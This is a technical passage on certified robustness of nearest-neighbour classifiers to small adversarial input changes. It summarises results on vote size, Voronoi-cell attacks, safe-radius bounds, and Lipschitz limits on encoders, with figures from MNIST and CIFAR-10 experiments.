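9. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs with every threshold in place, the share of ordinary inputs rejected, and the number of inputs attacked. With only 100 inputs, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

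## What can be proved about small perturbations

Even a thorough test can miss a stronger attack, but a proof can show that no change to the input up to a stated size will succeed. Researchers have proved a good deal about nearest-neighbour votes on raw inputs such as pixels, but most of these results aren't useful when the distances are measured between embeddings from an ordinary encoder.

### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

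*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) compares kNN with the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of each label at every point to pick the more likely one. The paper considers two classes and measures robustness as the l2 distance from an input to the closest point that gets a different label.

If k stays fixed, the distance an attacker must move an input to change its predicted label shrinks to zero as the datastore grows, wherever both labels are possible. Suppose k is 3, and 90 per cent of the examples in some region are cats and 10 per cent are dogs. The chance that three given neighbours are all dogs is one in a thousand. But with enough data, thousands of separate groups of three lie very close to any input, and at least one is almost certain to be all dogs. The attacker only has to move the input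 to that group. Accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because with unlimited data even a single nearest neighbour would be right 82 per cent of the time in this region, compared with 90 per cent for the best possible classifier.

The problem disappears where labels are certain. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* that even a classifier using a single nearest neighbour is robust in that case.

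Where labels are uncertain, a much larger k is enough. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that kNN approaches the robustness of the best possible classifier if k is at least of the order of

√(d · n · ln n),

where d is the number of values in each input and n is the number of stored examples. With that many voters, the share of each label is close to its true probability in every neighbourhood at once, so the attacker can't find an unlucky one.

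MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, so the formula gives about 22,750 neighbours, leaving aside an unknown constant. Each digit has only about 6,000 images, so most of the neighbours would have to be images of other digits. A larger datastore helps, because k grows more slowly than n, but it would need about 150 million images to bring k down to 1 per cent of the entries. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call this k too high for practical use. They leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

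One way to get a guarantee is to edit the datastore so that examples with different labels lie far apart. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) does this by removing as few examples as possible until any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. Any input less than r from a stored cat is then more than r from every stored example of another class, so its nearest neighbour must be a cat. Finding the smallest set to remove is quick with two classes and NP-hard with three or more, but the guarantee holds for any removal that leaves examples with different labels at least 2r apart.

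Pruning needs no training, so it suits a post-hoc defence, but the results depend on the data. In tests by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, a pruned datastore was more accurate than an ordinary one at every attack size on two datasets, one with only two features per example and the other with seven. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate only under large ones.

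Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that, in the worst case, some loss is unavoidable even with perfect knowledge of the class probabilities, because an attacker can push inputs near the boundary between classes across it. Their classifier fits smooth curves instead of counting neighbours, but it also has to average over a wide region. In a moderately smooth problem, the width of that region grows with the square root of the attack size. Ignoring constants, an attack of size 0.01 calls for a width of 0.1.

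### Exact answers for a single neighbour

With k = 1, the exact attack by Yang and colleagues searches the Voronoi cells, the regions around wrong-class examples, for the point closest to the input. The cells have flat walls because the points equally far from two examples form a plane halfway between them, so finding the closest point in one cell is a standard optimisation problem.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, found a way to skip most of the cells. To bring an image z closer to a wrong-class example w than to a right-class example c, the attacker must cross the plane halfway between w and c. The distance from z to that plane is

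(‖z − w‖² − ‖z − c‖²) / (2‖w − c‖).

Suppose z is 2 units from c and 5 from w, and c and w are 6 units apart. The distance from z to the boundary where c and w are equally near is (25 − 4) / 12 = 1.75, so no smaller change to z can make w the nearest neighbour. If the attacker already has a successful change of size 1.6, the search for a smaller one can ignore w.

On MNIST, this test cut the number of cells to examine from about 54,000 per image to between two and three. The exact calculation took about three minutes for 100 images, and the smallest successful changes averaged 1.49. Moving each image straight towards a nearby image of another digit required an average change of 1.85, because the shortest path into a cell rarely leads towards its centre.

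The defender can also use the plane distances to calculate a guaranteed safe radius without solving an optimisation problem. For each wrong-class example, the defender takes the largest distance over the right-class examples. The smallest of these is the safe radius. On MNIST it averaged 1.37, only 8 per cent below the exact value.

A single-nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels can be easier to verify than a neural network. Wang, Liu and colleagues proved that its error on MNIST was 27.1 per cent under l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, compared with 3.4 per cent on ordinary digits. A small neural network misclassified 1.1 per cent of ordinary digits and 81.7 per cent of attacked ones, and the verification method they used could not guarantee any of its predictions. On clothing pictures, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error rose from 23.5 per cent to 78.3 per cent under attack. Wang,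 Liu and colleagues do not recommend the method for harder images such as CIFAR-10, where its ordinary accuracy is poor.

For larger k, there are too many cells to search, because each set of k neighbours can have its own cell. Searching only nearby cells makes the attack feasible but no longer exact. In a comparison by Sitawarin and Wagner with k = 5 and 2,000 stored images, this approximate search took 44 hours and found changes averaging 3.25. Their gradient attack took five minutes and found smaller changes, averaging 3.09.

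The guarantee from the plane distances extends to any k with almost no extra computation, but it becomes less precise. For a classifier that distinguishes zeros from eights, Wang, Liu and colleagues placed the average smallest change that alters the prediction between 2.27 and 2.49 with k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 with k = 9.

### From pixels to embeddings

When the system compares embeddings, these methods show how far the embedding must move to change the prediction, but not how much the pixels must change, because an encoder can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the embedding. Poisoning certificates avoid this difficulty because they assume the attacker changes the stored examples and leaves the input alone.

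A guarantee for the pixels needs a limit on how much the encoder stretches distances. Suppose that changing the input by any l2 distance never moves the embedding by more than L times that distance. The smallest L for which this is true is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Let a be the distance from the input's embedding to the nearest stored example with the predicted label, and b the distance to the nearest one with any other label. For a change δ:

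1. The embedding moves by at most L‖δ‖, so an example with the predicted label is still within a + L‖δ‖.
2. Every example with another label is still at least b − L‖δ‖ away.
3. The prediction therefore stays the same if a + L‖δ‖ < b − L‖δ‖, which means ‖δ‖ < (b − a) / 2L.

If b is 5 and a is 2, the safe radius is 1.5 for L = 1 and 0.15 for L = 10. This assumes the worst arrangement, with the two examples on exactly opposite sides of the input, 7 units apart. If they are 6 units apart, the plane formula shows that the rival cannot become the nearer of the two for changes smaller than 1.75 / L.

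The argument also works for a vote. With k = 5, a label wins outright if its third-nearest example is closer than the third-nearest example of all other labels combined. If those distances are 2.4 and 5.1, the safe radius is 1.35 / L. Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves that all k neighbours stay the same under a stricter condition, based on the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th neighbours. This gap is usually tiny in a dense datastore.

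A known limit on the stretch can be too large to give a useful guarantee. Touza's system learns a distance measure that varies from place to place, with a proven limit on how quickly those distances can change. With the paper's settings, the constant that replaces L is over 1,200, so a difference of 3 between b and a would guarantee safety only against changes of about 0.001.

For ordinary encoders, L is large or unknown. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much several MNIST encoders stretched very small changes. The average was 26 times for an ordinary classifier and 1.8 times for one adversarially trained against l2 attacks. L must cover the worst case, so it is at least 26 for the ordinary classifier. Distances of 5 and 2 would then guarantee a radius of at most 0.06. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer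 network, so a team that downloads a large encoder is unlikely to know its L.

Rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the safe radius, because dividing every embedding by 10, for example, divides both L and b − a by 10.

### Training the encoder to limit the stretch

Sitawarin and Wagner also built an encoder with L = 1 as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct images accurately and to keep the compressed versions of different digits apart. The table shows the guarantees for a single nearest neighbour on MNIST, using either the pixels or the embeddings from different layers of the encoder.

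| What the search compares | Accuracy, no attack | Average safe radius | Safe up to 0.5 | Safe up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The guarantee was strongest on raw pixels, and the encoder added at most 0.7 points of accuracy. Setting the encoder's Lipschitz constant L to 1 prevents it from stretching distances but lets it shrink them, so the gap between the right class and the others narrowed from layer to layer. An attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, about twice the guaranteed radius, so the smallest change that alters the prediction averages somewhere between those two values.

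The paper's main figures, 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10, are the average changes an early attack needed to fool a vote among 75 neighbours, so they are not guarantees. Sitawarin and Wagner's stronger 2020 attack needed smaller changes to fool similar votes on MNIST. The MNIST figure came from an ordinary autoencoder without the limit on L, and the same vote on raw pixels gave 3.14. The CIFAR-10 figure came from an adversarially trained network.

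Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, limit the stretch with a penalty during training. They add random noise to each training image x to get a second image y, and penalise the encoder φ by

max{‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖², 0}.

The penalty is zero if the embedding moves by no more than L times the size of the noise. The encoder is then frozen, and one prototype image is fitted per class. A new image gets the label of the prototype whose embedding is closest to its own.

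On MNIST, this system classified about 52.9 per cent of images correctly under a PGD attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.20, but almost none without the penalty. Ordinary accuracy was about 98 per cent either way. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.2 to 76.5 per cent, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed the same average change of 0.194 with or without it.

Khan and colleagues prove that a safe radius of ε between embeddings becomes a safe radius of ε / L between inputs, but they describe their robustness results as empirical. The penalty checks only random pairs, and the trained encoder exceeded the limit on 25 per cent of them on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, making the penalty 100 times heavier cut ordinary accuracy from 76 to 31 per cent, and the encoder still exceeded the limit on 13 per cent of pairs.

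The proof also uses the l2 norm, while the 52.9 per cent comes from an l-infinity attack. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.20 gives an l2 size of 5.6, so an l2 guarantee would need a radius of at least 5.6 to cover every such attack. The PGD attack used only one random start, and a stronger attack might lower the 52.9 per cent. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues had mistakenly included the stretch penalty in the error that the attack was meant to increase, which made the system look much more robust than it was.

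Both methods train the encoder, so they lose the savings expected from a post-hoc defence. Khan and colleagues' penalty needs only one extra forward pass per batch, so it takes much less compute than adversarial training, but the defender still has to train the network and rebuild the datastore. Both papers tested small networks on small images. A team with a frozen foundation model can measure b − a for every input, but it also needs a usable limit on L to convert that gap into a guaranteed radius in pixels with this bound.
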